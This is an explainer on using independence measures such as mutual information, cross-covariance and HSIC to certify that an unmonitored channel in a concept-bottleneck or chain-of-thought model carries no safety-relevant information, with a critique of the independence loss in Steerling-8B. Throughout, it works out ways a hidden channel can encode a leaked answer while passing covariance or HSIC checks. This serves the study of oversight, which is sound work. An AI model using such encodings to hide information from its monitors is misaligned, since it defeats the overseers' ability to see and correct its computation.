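# Statistical independence measures as evidence about hidden model computation

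## What would it mean to certify that a channel carries nothing safety-relevant?

Two quantities are statistically independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Statisticians have many measures of how far a pair of quantities departs from independence, and machine-learning researchers have adopted several of them to inspect trained neural networks and, as penalties during training, to shape new ones. These measures are relevant to AI safety because some models have a part that people can read and a part that they can't. If the unreadable part shows no measurable dependence on anything worrying, watching the readable part may be enough. That depends on which two things someone compared and what kind of evidence the comparison provides.

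The clearest cases are concept bottleneck models, networks that first score a list of human-labelled concepts and then predict from those scores alone. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a network that detects whiskers and a tail and predicts "cat". Such a model can be accurate only if the labels cover everything in the input that matters for the task, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real sets of labels usually do not. Designers therefore often add a side channel, an unlabelled path that carries the information the labels miss. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), a language model's internal state passes through a layer of labelled neurons (world, sport, business and technology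 for news text) and, in parallel, a layer of unlabelled ones. A final layer uses both to score every possible next word.

Suppose a model of this design is answering exam questions. Half of its prompts contain a leaked answer, which the model has been told to ignore, and an overseer wants to know which prompts these are. The safety-relevant variable, S, is 1 when the prompt contains a leaked answer and 0 otherwise. The labelled concept scores are the monitored channel, K, because the overseer reads them. The unlabelled remainder is the unmonitored channel, U, and the word the model produces from K and U together is the output, O. For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, K is the written chain of thought and U is whatever reaches the answer by another route.

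In practice K and U are long lists of numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats K as one labelled concept and U as one unlabelled unit, each either on or off, across 1,000 invented prompts.

### Independence, mutual information and conditional independence

Suppose the counts for U and K come out like this:

| | K off | K on |
|---|---|---|
| U off | 420 | 280 |
| U on | 180 | 120 |

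U is on in 30 percent of the prompts where K is off (180 of 600) and in 30 percent of those where K is on (120 of 400). Knowing K does not help predict U, so the two are independent. Formally, Pr(U = u, K = k) = Pr(U = u) × Pr(K = k) for every combination of values. For example, the probability that both are on is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 120 prompts in 1,000.

U and S might look different:

| | No hint (S = 0) | Hint (S = 1) |
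|---|---|---|
| U off | 410 | 90 |
| U on | 90 | 410 |

Someone who sees U on and bets on a hint now wins 82 percent of the time instead of 50. Mutual information expresses this dependence in bits. Its formula compares each cell with what independence would have put there:

I(U;S) = Σ Pr(u,s) × log₂ [ Pr(u,s) / (Pr(u) Pr(s)) ]

If the two variables were independent, every cell would hold 250 prompts, so the sum is 0.82 × log₂(410/250) + 0.18 × log₂(90/250) = 0.32 bits. Knowing for certain whether a hint is present would provide one bit here, so U provides about a third of that information. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

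Now bring K back in. Suppose K is a concept labelled "worked solution", which tends to be on when the prompt contains a hint. Splitting the same 1,000 prompts by K gives:

| | K off, no hint | K off, hint | K on, no hint | K on, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U off | 405 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| U on | 45 | 5 | 45 | 405 |

Among prompts with K off, a hint is present 10 percent of the time whether U is off (45 of 450) or on (5 of 50). With K on, the figure is 90 percent either way. Once the overseer has looked at K, U adds no information about whether a hint is present. This is conditional independence: Pr(U,S | K) = Pr(U | K) × Pr(S | K). The conditional mutual information, I(U;S | K), measures the remaining dependence in bits by averaging the mutual information within each value of K. Here it is zero, so K already supplied all of the 0.32 bits in the previous table.

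### Three claims about one channel

An assurance about the unlabelled remainder could mean that U is independent of K, of S, or of S given K. A model can easily satisfy one of these conditions without satisfying the others. The table below gives the information in bits for four possible models, each with K on in half of the prompts.

| What the unlabelled unit does | I(U;K) | I(U;S) | I(U;S given K) |
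|---|---|---|---|
| Copies S, while K is unrelated to S | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies K, while K is unrelated to S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows K, while K tracks S (the counts above) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Is on when exactly one of K and S is 1, while K is unrelated to S | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Many training penalties aim to make U independent of K. Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, penalise covariance between labelled biological concepts and the "unknown factors" of a cell. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) penalises HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence, between the same two blocks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply a covariance penalty in their language model Steerling-8B. Sun and colleagues use an adversary instead. They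 train a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unlabelled layer, and they train that layer to push the classifier's accuracy toward chance.

Keeping copies of a concept out of U is useful because turning the concept up or down in K should then change the output, with no copy in U to counteract the edit. Sun and colleagues tested this by switching on one topic neuron and having a separate classifier check whether the generated text matched the topic. On news text, the match rate was 0.85 with the adversary and 0.52 without it.

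None of this involves S. When U copies the hint and K is unrelated to it, the dependence between U and K is zero, so the penalty has nothing to reduce, and the whole secret is in the channel that nobody reads. The penalty encourages this split. Andersson and colleagues state that theirs pushes variation not specific to the concepts into the unknown factors, and Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, describe the side channel as meant to encode "necessary, but missing information". One of their test sets, CIFAR-100, has 100 image classes in 20 groups of five, and the model gets only the groups as labelled concepts. Knowing the group allows a correct guess at the class 20 percent of the time. A side channel that held only the position within the group, one to five, would be independent of the labels and would carry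 everything they omit about the class, about 2.3 bits per image.

The error also runs the other way. A unit that copies a harmless concept gets the full penalty and threatens nobody.

Independence from K is a safety claim in one situation, when S is one of the labelled concepts and its score tracks S exactly, because a U that is independent of K is then also independent of S. Sun and colleagues gave one chatbot a labelled neuron for harmful queries, so their penalty is appropriate for that fact. But an overseer with a reliable label for S can read S directly from the label. Unmonitored channels are a concern mostly because they may carry facts that nobody thought to label.

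If U is independent of S, someone who sees only U can guess S no better than chance. The model's final layer, however, takes both U and K as input. In the last line of the table, neither channel alone carries any information about the hint, but together they determine it completely.

That leaves independence of U from S given K. If it holds, an overseer who reads only K loses no information about S by ignoring U, which is close to what people mean when they say that monitoring K is enough. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) bases its definition of "conditional interpretability" on a formula of the same form, with the model's task in place of S. The definition requires that, given the concepts, no other input feature carries further information about the task. This independence does not guarantee that K is informative, because it also holds when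 neither channel reveals the hint. It also allows U to contain a lot of information about S, as long as K contains the same information. Of the three claims, it is the hardest to establish from data, for reasons that impossibility results make precise.

The chain rule for mutual information links the claims: I(U; K and S together) = I(U;K) + I(U;S | K). If U is independent of K, and independent of S given K, both terms on the right are zero, so U is also independent of S. No other pair of the claims implies the third, as the table shows.

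The word "leakage" has several meanings in this literature. Zabounidis and colleagues use it to mean that the side channel repeats what the concepts already contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the extra information about the label that graded concept scores hold beyond yes-or-no concepts. The leakage that matters to an overseer is information about S that someone could recover from a channel not supposed to carry it. A model can score well on either of the first two kinds of leakage and badly on this one.

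### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if U depends on S, the hint may not affect the answer, because the final layer may not use the part of U that contains information about S. Madsen and colleagues make this objection to probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read facts out of a network's activations. A probe's success shows that a fact can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it.

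Measuring how much a model uses a side channel requires an intervention. Debot and Marra run a model normally, then run it again with the side channel replaced by something unrelated to the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the fraction of predictions that stay the same. The score can be low even when U gives an overseer no information beyond K. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two labelled concepts is on. A linear final layer cannot compute that from the two concepts, so an accurate model has to compute it in the side channel. The prediction then depends on U, even though U is a function of K.

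For reassurance, though, it is safer to bound what information is present. If U adds no information about the hint beyond what K provides, no final layer can extract more about the hint than K alone provides, however it combines U and K.

### Estimates, tests and certificates

An overseer has to estimate the true probabilities from a sample. Suppose the hint is present in 27 of the 50 prompts where U is on and in 23 of the 50 where U is off. The estimated dependence is then a gap of 8 percentage points. By itself, this estimate has no margin of error, and it is not obvious what size of gap would be acceptable. Zabounidis and colleagues similarly concede that nobody knows what threshold for the correlation and mutual-information measures in their field would be enough to prevent leakage in a given dataset.

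The usual next step is a significance test of the hypothesis that U and S are independent. A standard chi-squared test on these counts gives a P value of about 0.42, so it does not reject independence, but this does not show that U and S are independent. A P value measures how well the data fit the hypothesis together with the test's other assumptions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that it is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. According to *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, a non-significant result means only that the data are unsurprising if there is no effect. They may be equally unsurprising if there is a large one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −12 to +28 points, and at the upper end a reader of U would guess the hint correctly 64 percent of the time.

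With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the test overwhelmingly rejects independence, but the interval for the gap shrinks to between 6 and 10 points. The larger sample therefore gives the overseer much better grounds for reassurance, even though it fails the independence test that the smaller sample passes.

The reason is that a test of exact independence limits only the risk of wrongly concluding that there is dependence, as *Testing for practically significant dependencies in high dimensions* (2022) points out. An overseer is worried about wrongly concluding that there is independence. To limit that risk, the overseer can choose a tolerable amount of dependence, Δ, and test the hypothesis that the true dependence is at least that large. Rejecting this hypothesis supports near-independence at a known error rate. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in metric spaces via distance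 correlations* (2024) constructs a test of this type, and *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) does so for tables of counts like the ones above. With Δ set at 10 points and a 5 percent error rate, the 10,000 prompts are just enough and the 100 prompts are far too few.

Only an upper bound that holds with stated confidence can serve as a certificate. Such a bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the leakage is at most ε." The certificate must give both numbers, and the arithmetic must be right. Debot and Marra illustrate the step from estimate to interval with a score of 60 percent on 1,000 examples, for which they report a 95 percent interval of 58 to 62 percent. But Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, gives about 4.3 points either side, and an interval as narrow as theirs would need about 4,600 examples.

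Their interval also covers only one reader of the side channel, the model's own final layer, whereas a certificate that bounds leakage has to hold for every possible reader. For a unit that is either on or off, this requirement adds no work, because the gap between the two cases determines how well any reader can guess. When U has thousands of real-valued coordinates, there are endless ways to read it, and a bound on what one classifier recovers doesn't limit what another might recover.

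## How do cross-covariance and HSIC measure dependence?

X and Y stand for any two quantities an overseer might compare, such as the unmonitored channel U and the safety-relevant variable S. When both are numbers, their covariance is the average of (X − its mean) × (Y − its mean). It is positive when X and Y tend to be above their means together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. HSIC extends this idea to relationships that covariance misses.

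### Covariance between coordinates

A network's activations are lists of numbers, so every coordinate of X has a covariance with every coordinate of Y. Together these form the cross-covariance matrix:

C = E[(X − E[X]) (Y − E[Y])ᵀ]

E is the average over the whole distribution. The squared Frobenius norm of the cross-covariance matrix C is the sum of its squared entries, ‖C‖² = Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Yⱼ)². A cross-covariance penalty estimates this norm from the current batch of data and adds it, or a rescaled version of it, to the training loss.

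If X and Y are independent, every entry of the cross-covariance matrix is zero, but every entry can also be zero when X and Y are dependent. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 when X is nonzero and 0 otherwise. X determines Y completely, so their mutual information equals the full entropy of Y, 0.92 bits. But their covariance is 0 because the contributions from X = 1 and X = −1 cancel. A unit in a network would behave like this if it stayed near zero on ordinary prompts and became either strongly positive or strongly negative when a prompt contained a leaked answer.

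Real data can also show dependence with almost no correlation. Ramdas and Wehbe (2014), in *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes*, plot 35 laboratory measurements of optical transmittance against wavelength. The plot shows a nonlinear relationship, but the correlation is 0.035, with a P value of 0.84. Zero cross-covariance does imply independence when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, as they also point out, but ordinary training does not ensure that activations are jointly Gaussian.

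### What zero cross-covariance rules out

Zero cross-covariance does have an exact meaning in terms of prediction. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove it for a feature vector U and a label S with a finite number of classes. They write each class as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The following conditions are equivalent:

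- Every coordinate of U has zero covariance with every coordinate of S.
- The average of U is the same in every class.
- For every convex loss function, no linear predictor b + WU has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

A loss function is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

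The link between the covariances and the class averages is one line of algebra:

Cov(Uᵢ, Sⱼ) = Pr(S = j) × (E[Uᵢ | S = j] − E[Uᵢ])

Since every class has positive probability, the left side is zero exactly when the class average equals the overall average. Suppose all the class averages are equal. By convexity, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is its prediction at the class average, which is the same for every class. Always predicting that constant therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if a constant predictor is optimal under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights W must be zero there, so the class averages must be equal.

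In the example above, X averages zero both when Y is 0 and when Y is 1. A linear probe trained to predict Y from X therefore does no better than one that ignores X, even though the absolute value of X gives Y exactly. The paper also derives the smallest linear edit that gives a representation zero covariance with the label. The edit rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions that covary with the label, and reverses the rescaling. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) notes that nonlinear probes can still recover the label afterwards.

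The word "convex" also matters, because the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. Suppose a unit takes these values:

| | 90 percent of prompts | 10 percent of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | −1 | 9 |
| Hint | 1 | −9 |

The unit's average is zero in both rows, so its covariance with the hint is zero and the theorem applies. Yet the linear classifier "guess a hint if the unit is positive" is right 90 percent of the time. The theorem guarantees that minimising cross-entropy over linear probes will not find such a classifier, even though one exists.

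The theorem requires one-hot labels, so it doesn't apply to penalties that compare U with graded concept scores. For graded scores, zero cross-covariance means that the linear predictor from U with the lowest squared error is a constant.

### From coordinates to kernel features

One remedy is to add more features before computing covariances. In the example, Y equals X², so adding X² as a second coordinate of X gives a covariance of 2/9 with Y. We may not know which features to add, but kernels let us include a great many at once.

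A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two values are. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x), possibly infinite, and the similarity of two values is the inner product of their feature lists: k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

| Kernel | Similarity of x and x′ | Corresponding features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x · x′ | The coordinates themselves |
| Equality | 1 if x = x′, otherwise 0 | One yes-or-no indicator for each possible value |
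| Gaussian | exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ²) | Infinitely many smooth functions of x |

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. *The HSIC Bottleneck* (Ma, Lewis and Kleijn, 2020) explains intuitively that the Gaussian kernel's features reflect all the moments of the data, not just the mean, because the exponential expands into a series with powers of every order.

HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the cross-covariance between the kernel features of X and the kernel features of Y. This norm extends the Frobenius norm to matrices with infinitely many rows and columns. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005).

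With equality kernels the calculation needs only a small table. The features are indicators such as "X is −1" and "Y is 0", and the covariance of two indicators is the probability that both hold minus the product of their separate probabilities. For the example, these gaps are:

| | X = −1 | X = 0 | X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 0 − 1/9 = −1/9 | 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 | 0 − 1/9 = −1/9 |
| Y = 1 | 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 | 0 − 2/9 = −2/9 | 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 |

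The squares of the six gaps add up to 12/81, or 4/27. HSIC is therefore about 0.148 for a pair of variables whose covariance is zero.

### Computing HSIC from a sample

Nobody can write down infinitely many features, but the calculation doesn't require them. It needs only the similarities between observations. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, use this estimate for a sample of m pairs:

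HSIC = tr(KHLH) / m²

In this formula, K and L are kernel matrices (this K is unrelated to the monitored channel). The entry of K in row i and column j is the similarity of observations i and j in X, and L holds the same for Y. The matrix H has 1 − 1/m on the diagonal and −1/m everywhere else. Multiplying a kernel matrix by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. The trace, tr, is then the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred matrices. This sum is large when observations that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y.

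The sample (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) contains one observation of each kind. With equality kernels, K is the identity matrix because all three X values differ. L is the identity matrix with additional 1s at positions (1, 3) and (3, 1), because the first and third Y values match. The trace is 4/3, and dividing by 9 gives 4/27 again.

With linear kernels the formula returns the cross-covariance penalty. Put the observed X values in the rows of a matrix A and the Y values in the rows of B. Then K = AAᵀ and L = BBᵀ, and rearranging the trace gives

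tr(AAᵀHBBᵀH) / m² = ‖AᵀHB / m‖²

The matrix inside the norm on the right is the sample cross-covariance matrix. So the two penalties used to separate labelled concepts from unlabelled remainders are the same formula with different kernels.

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) computes HSIC between a language model's internal states for the prompt and for the answer, and flags the answer as a likely hallucination when the dependence is weak. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses HSIC to make a model unlearn text, by penalising dependence between the model's state before each word and the word that follows.

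### When zero means independence

A zero HSIC implies independence for some kernels but not others. A distribution's mean embedding is E[φ(X)], the average of the features over that distribution. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The linear kernel is not characteristic, because its mean embedding is the mean, and many distributions share a mean. The equality kernel is characteristic on a finite set, because its features are indicators, and their averages are the probabilities of each value. According to Ramdas and Wehbe, the Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth.

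HSIC can also be read as the squared distance between the embedding of the joint distribution of X and Y and the embedding of the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginals. If different joint distributions always have different embeddings, this distance is zero only when the two distributions are the same, which means X and Y are independent.

*A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) shows that HSIC is zero only under independence if each kernel is characteristic for its own variable. This avoids the need for a kernel that is characteristic for pairs (x, y), which can be hard to construct. The proof starts from the difference between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones, and assumes that every covariance between features is zero. Weighting the difference by any feature of X leaves a quantity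 spread over the values of Y. Its embedding is zero and Y's kernel is characteristic, so the quantity is zero for every set of Y values. For any fixed set of Y values, the difference is then a quantity spread over X that also has a zero embedding. X's kernel is characteristic, so this quantity is zero too, and the difference is zero everywhere. For three or more variables, *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (2017) shows that having a characteristic kernel for each variable may not be enough.

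Zero HSIC guarantees independence only if both kernels are characteristic. Gretton's example is a point placed at random on a circle around the origin, with a characteristic kernel for its horizontal position and a linear kernel for its vertical position. At any horizontal position, the point is as likely to be above the axis as below it. Its height therefore has zero covariance with every function of the horizontal position, so HSIC is zero even though the two positions are dependent. When S is a yes-or-no variable, an overseer mainly needs to check the kernel for U, because the kernel for S is rarely a problem. The mean of a variable that is 0 or 1 is its probability of being 1, so even a linear kernel is characteristic for S.

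Distance covariance uses distances between observations where HSIC uses similarities, but it centres them in the same way and averages their products. Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz (2020), in *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC*, note that the two are equivalent for a certain choice of kernel. That kernel is ½(‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖), and centring removes everything in it except the distance term. In the example, the squared distance covariance is 8/81, or about 0.099. Some tests for practically significant dependence use distance correlation, a normalised version of distance covariance.

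### The permutation test

These results concern population HSIC, the value for the true distribution. The sample estimate above is almost never exactly zero, even when X and Y are independent. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues show that if X and Y are independent and every observation has similarity 1 with itself, the estimate averages about (1 − a)(1 − b)/m, where a is the average similarity between two random draws of X and b is the same average for Y. If X and Y in the example had the same frequencies but were independent, the average for 30 observations would be about 0.01. An overseer who measures 0.01 therefore needs to know whether that is more than chance would produce.

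The permutation test answers this by creating data in which there is no dependence:

1. Compute HSIC on the observed pairs.
2. Keep the X values in order, shuffle the Y values at random and compute HSIC again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times.
4. Report the P value (1 + the number of shuffles with an HSIC at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

If X and Y are independent, the observed pairing is one more random pairing, so its HSIC is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 values. A test that rejects independence when the P value is at most 0.05 therefore wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Rindt and colleagues prove this for every sample size, and their proof uses no property of HSIC, so it holds for any other statistic. The proof requires the observations to be independent draws. Successive words in one chain of thought are not independent, so shuffling them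 individually would invalidate the test. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) deals with data in which nearby observations are related.

The three-observation sample shows why the estimate must be tested. Its HSIC equals the population value, 4/27, but every shuffle of the Y values also gives 4/27, so the P value is 1 and the sample provides no evidence of dependence. With ten observations of each kind, the HSIC is still 4/27, but only about one shuffle in ten million reaches it. A test with 200 random shuffles would then almost certainly give a P value of 1/201, the smallest possible with that many shuffles.

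Rindt and colleagues also prove that the power of the test approaches 1 as the sample grows, for any fixed dependence and suitable kernels. The observed HSIC converges to a positive value, while the HSIC values from shuffled data shrink to zero. The theorem doesn't give the sample size needed for high power, which can be very large when the data have many dimensions.

Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues tried the test on pairs of variables that were uncorrelated by construction. They rotated two independent variables together by an angle, with larger angles making the dependence easier to detect, and then added coordinates of pure noise. With a Gaussian kernel and 200 shuffles, the test generally did well at large angles but was unreliable at small ones. A competing test, which divides the space into cells and counts the observations in each, never detected the dependence when each variable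 had four coordinates, even with 2,048 observations. They also applied HSIC to English and French transcripts of Canadian parliamentary debates, using kernels that compare strings of text. With such a kernel, a test could use a written chain of thought without first turning it into a list of numbers.

### Why the size of HSIC is not a number of bits

Mutual information has a unit. HSIC does not, and Ma and colleagues say plainly that it has no interpretation in bits. The example shows how much its size depends on the kernel. Keep the equality kernel for Y and use a Gaussian kernel for X:

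| Bandwidth σ | HSIC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.148 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.92 |

The joint distribution of X and Y is the same in every row. At a bandwidth of 10, the kernel gives nearly the same similarity score to every pair of the values −1, 0 and 1. The small differences that remain reflect almost only the linear dependence between X and Y, which is zero here.

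Dividing X by 10 and leaving the kernel width σ at 1 has the same effect on HSIC as raising σ to 10. Mutual information does not change, because it is unaffected by any reversible relabelling of a representation. Simai and colleagues use this difference to prove that no formula can convert HSIC into mutual information. They take two pairs of variables with different amounts of mutual information and shrink one variable in each pair. Shrinking moves HSIC smoothly toward zero, so some amount of it gives both pairs the same HSIC while their mutual information remains different.

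A penalty with a fixed bandwidth can therefore fall during training because the activations shrank without losing any information. The common remedy is to set σ to the median distance between observations, as Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues did. This cancels any change of scale that affects all coordinates equally. It helps little if the coordinate that carries the hint shrinks while hundreds of others stay large, because the others determine the median.

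Normalising HSIC can, in principle, make it less dependent on the choice of kernel. *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence* (Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues, 2007) proposes a normalised version whose value, in the limit of infinite data, is the same for a wide class of kernels. Ma and colleagues trained networks with a normalised HSIC and found that the results still depended somewhat on the kernel width σ.

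HSIC does limit what a reader of X can learn about Y, but the limit depends on the reader. For any function f of X and any function g of Y that the kernel features can express,

|Cov(f(X), g(Y))| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖g‖ √HSIC

The norm ‖f‖ is small for functions that vary gently on the scale of the bandwidth and large for functions that vary sharply. Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound of this type for unlearning, showing that the rate at which a model correctly predicts words it should have forgotten exceeds a guessing baseline by at most C√HSIC. Here C measures how sharply the model's predictions change with its internal state. They can compute C because they know what reads that state, namely the model's own final layer. In the example with σ = 10, the rule "Y is 1 when X is nonzero" is still always right. Its norm is at least 41, so an HSIC of 0.00003 does not rule it out.

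## What does an independence loss inside a language model show?

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, was trained with a cross-covariance penalty. It writes by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words) block by block. Madsen and colleagues report the penalty's value on held-out text, 1.55 for the base model, as a measure of how well the model separates its labelled concepts from its unlabelled ones. An overseer's conclusions from that number depend on which parts of the model the penalty compares and on the scale of the penalty.

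### How the model splits its hidden state

At each position in the text, the network computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, a final linear layer turns h into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Steerling-8B first writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- The known part, k̂, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. The model gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the concepts' learned vectors, weighted by these scores.
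- The unknown part, û, has the same form but uses 101,196 concepts without labels, which the model develops during training.
- The residual, ε, is whatever remains: h − k̂ − û.

Because the final layer is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of a known, an unknown and a residual contribution, so an overseer can see how much the concept "state elections" added to the score of a particular word. The known scores are the monitored channel, K. The unmonitored channel, U, has two parts, û and ε.

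The independence loss compares k̂ with û. Take the n masked tokens in a batch, put their k̂ vectors in the rows of a matrix Φ and their û vectors in the rows of Ψ, and subtract the average of each column. With d = 4,096, the loss is

L = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d² (n − 1))

This loss updates only the unknown head, the small network that produces û, so it cannot change the labelled concepts to fit the unlabelled ones. But if only û changes, the residual changes to compensate and h stays the same. Anything the penalty removes from û therefore remains in the sum that the final layer receives.

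Training discourages heavy use of the residual by randomly dropping it. In mid-training, a later stage of 150 billion tokens, Madsen and colleagues found that the independence loss no longer constrained the residual, and they added a second term that penalises covariance between ε and k̂. The figure of 1.55 comes from the model after this stage but still compares only k̂ with û.

### Why a linear measure is enough for attribution

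Madsen and colleagues chose a linear kernel because the rest of the calculation is linear. If W is the final layer's weights for one token, the known and unknown contributions to its logit are k̂ · W and û · W. When every covariance between k̂ and û is zero, these contributions are uncorrelated for every token. The variance of their sum is then the sum of their variances, with no shared variation to assign to either part. A stricter measure would also penalise forms of dependence that do not affect this breakdown of the variance.

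The argument works for attribution but not for what the output can reveal, because the model picks the token with the largest logit, and that choice is not a linear function of û. Suppose one direction of û has a value u that is 0 when a prompt has no leaked answer, and +5 or −5 with equal probability when it has one. The final layer gives token A a logit of u, token B a logit of −u and token C a logit of 1. The model then picks C without a leaked answer and A or B with one. The covariance between u and the presence of a leaked answer is zero, but the chosen token always reveals whether the prompt has one.

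### What a loss of 1.55 measures

The sample cross-covariance matrix is Ĉ = ΨᵀΦ / (n − 1). Substituting it into the loss gives

L = (n − 1) ‖Ĉ‖² / d²

Since Ĉ has d² entries, the loss is n − 1 times the average squared covariance between a coordinate of û and a coordinate of k̂.

The loss depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every value in both k̂ and û multiplies the loss by 16 but leaves every correlation unchanged.

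Like the sample HSIC, it also has a floor above zero. If û and k̂ are independent and the tokens are independent draws, the expected square of each sample covariance is the product of the two coordinates' variances divided by n − 1. Averaging over all pairs gives

E[L] = (average variance of û's coordinates) × (average variance of k̂'s coordinates)

The number of tokens cancels, so a larger batch does not lower the floor. If both average variances were 1.25, the expected loss would be about 1.56 even without dependence. But if both were 0.1, the floor would be 0.01, and a loss of 1.55 would be strong evidence of dependence. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, which usually raises the floor further. Pairing the û vectors from one document with the k̂ vectors from another and recomputing the loss would show whether the original loss is higher than expected without dependence.

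Finally, real covariance adds to the loss in proportion to the batch size n, while the floor stays constant. Two losses are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of tokens.

Averaging over 16.8 million pairs of coordinates can also hide a strong dependence between two directions. Suppose one direction of û exactly copies one direction of k̂, both with variance 1, in a batch of 8,192 masked tokens. The copy adds 8,192 / 4,096², or about 0.0005, to the loss, which is too little to detect even an exact copy of a labelled concept from a loss rounded to 1.55.

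### The loss during and after training

The loss changed considerably between stages of training, and not always in the same direction as concept contribution, a measure of how much of each logit comes from the two sets of concepts together:

| | End of pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |

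During pretraining, the independence loss stayed near zero for about two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two scheduled changes that made training harder at the same time. The training procedure gradually masked more of the text, up to about 80 percent, and replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones less often, so the final layer depended more on the predictions. They conclude that the two heads came to rely on overlapping information.

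Their evidence is the timing, which they show by plotting the schedules over the loss. They did not see the effect in smaller models. Mid-training changed the masking, the penalty, the data and the learning rate together, so the later fall cannot be traced to a single cause either.

Growth in the activations could also have raised the loss. Because of the floor, two independent representations with substantial variance cannot have a loss near zero, so the low values early in training suggest that at least one of k̂ and û hardly varied. Concept contribution rose along with the loss, as it would if k̂ and û grew. Growth could also explain the rise during instruction tuning. If both representations grew by 17 percent with their correlations unchanged, the loss would go from 1.55 to about 2.9. Mid-training doesn't fit this pattern, since contribution rose while the loss fell.

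Madsen and colleagues also asked whether separation improves with scale. They trained a series of smaller models, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated to 8B. One curve uses only the total amount of computation, and the other uses the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately:

| Curve | Variance explained in the small models | Predicted loss at 8B | Measured loss |
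|---|---|---|---|
| Computation only | 75% | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Parameters and tokens | 94% | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The paper describes the result as better than predicted, which is true of the first curve. The measured loss is two and a half times what the second curve predicts, and that curve fits the small models more closely. However, the second curve has five free parameters and the first has three, so its closer fit does not guarantee better extrapolation, and it extrapolated worse for another of the paper's metrics. Both curves are extrapolated a long way, since Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models in the series. The 90 percent interval for the value that the loss approaches with unlimited computation runs from 0 to 3.7 on the first curve and from 0 to 1.9 on the second. The measured value is compatible with improvement, with no further improvement, and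 with a change of scale.

Near the end of training, the small models switched to the settings that a finished model uses, which include keeping only the 128 strongest unlabelled concepts for each token. The independence loss fell from 30–80 to 5–20, while the other interpretability metrics barely changed. Part of that fall may have nothing to do with separation, because dropping all but 128 of about 100,000 terms from û could easily change its variance.

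### What goes through the residual

The concept contribution metric adds the absolute sizes of the known and unknown contributions to a logit, then divides by the total for all three contributions. Because it counts unlabelled concepts as a success, a model that sent everything through û would score 1. A score of 0.876 therefore doesn't show that the overseer can read most of the computation.

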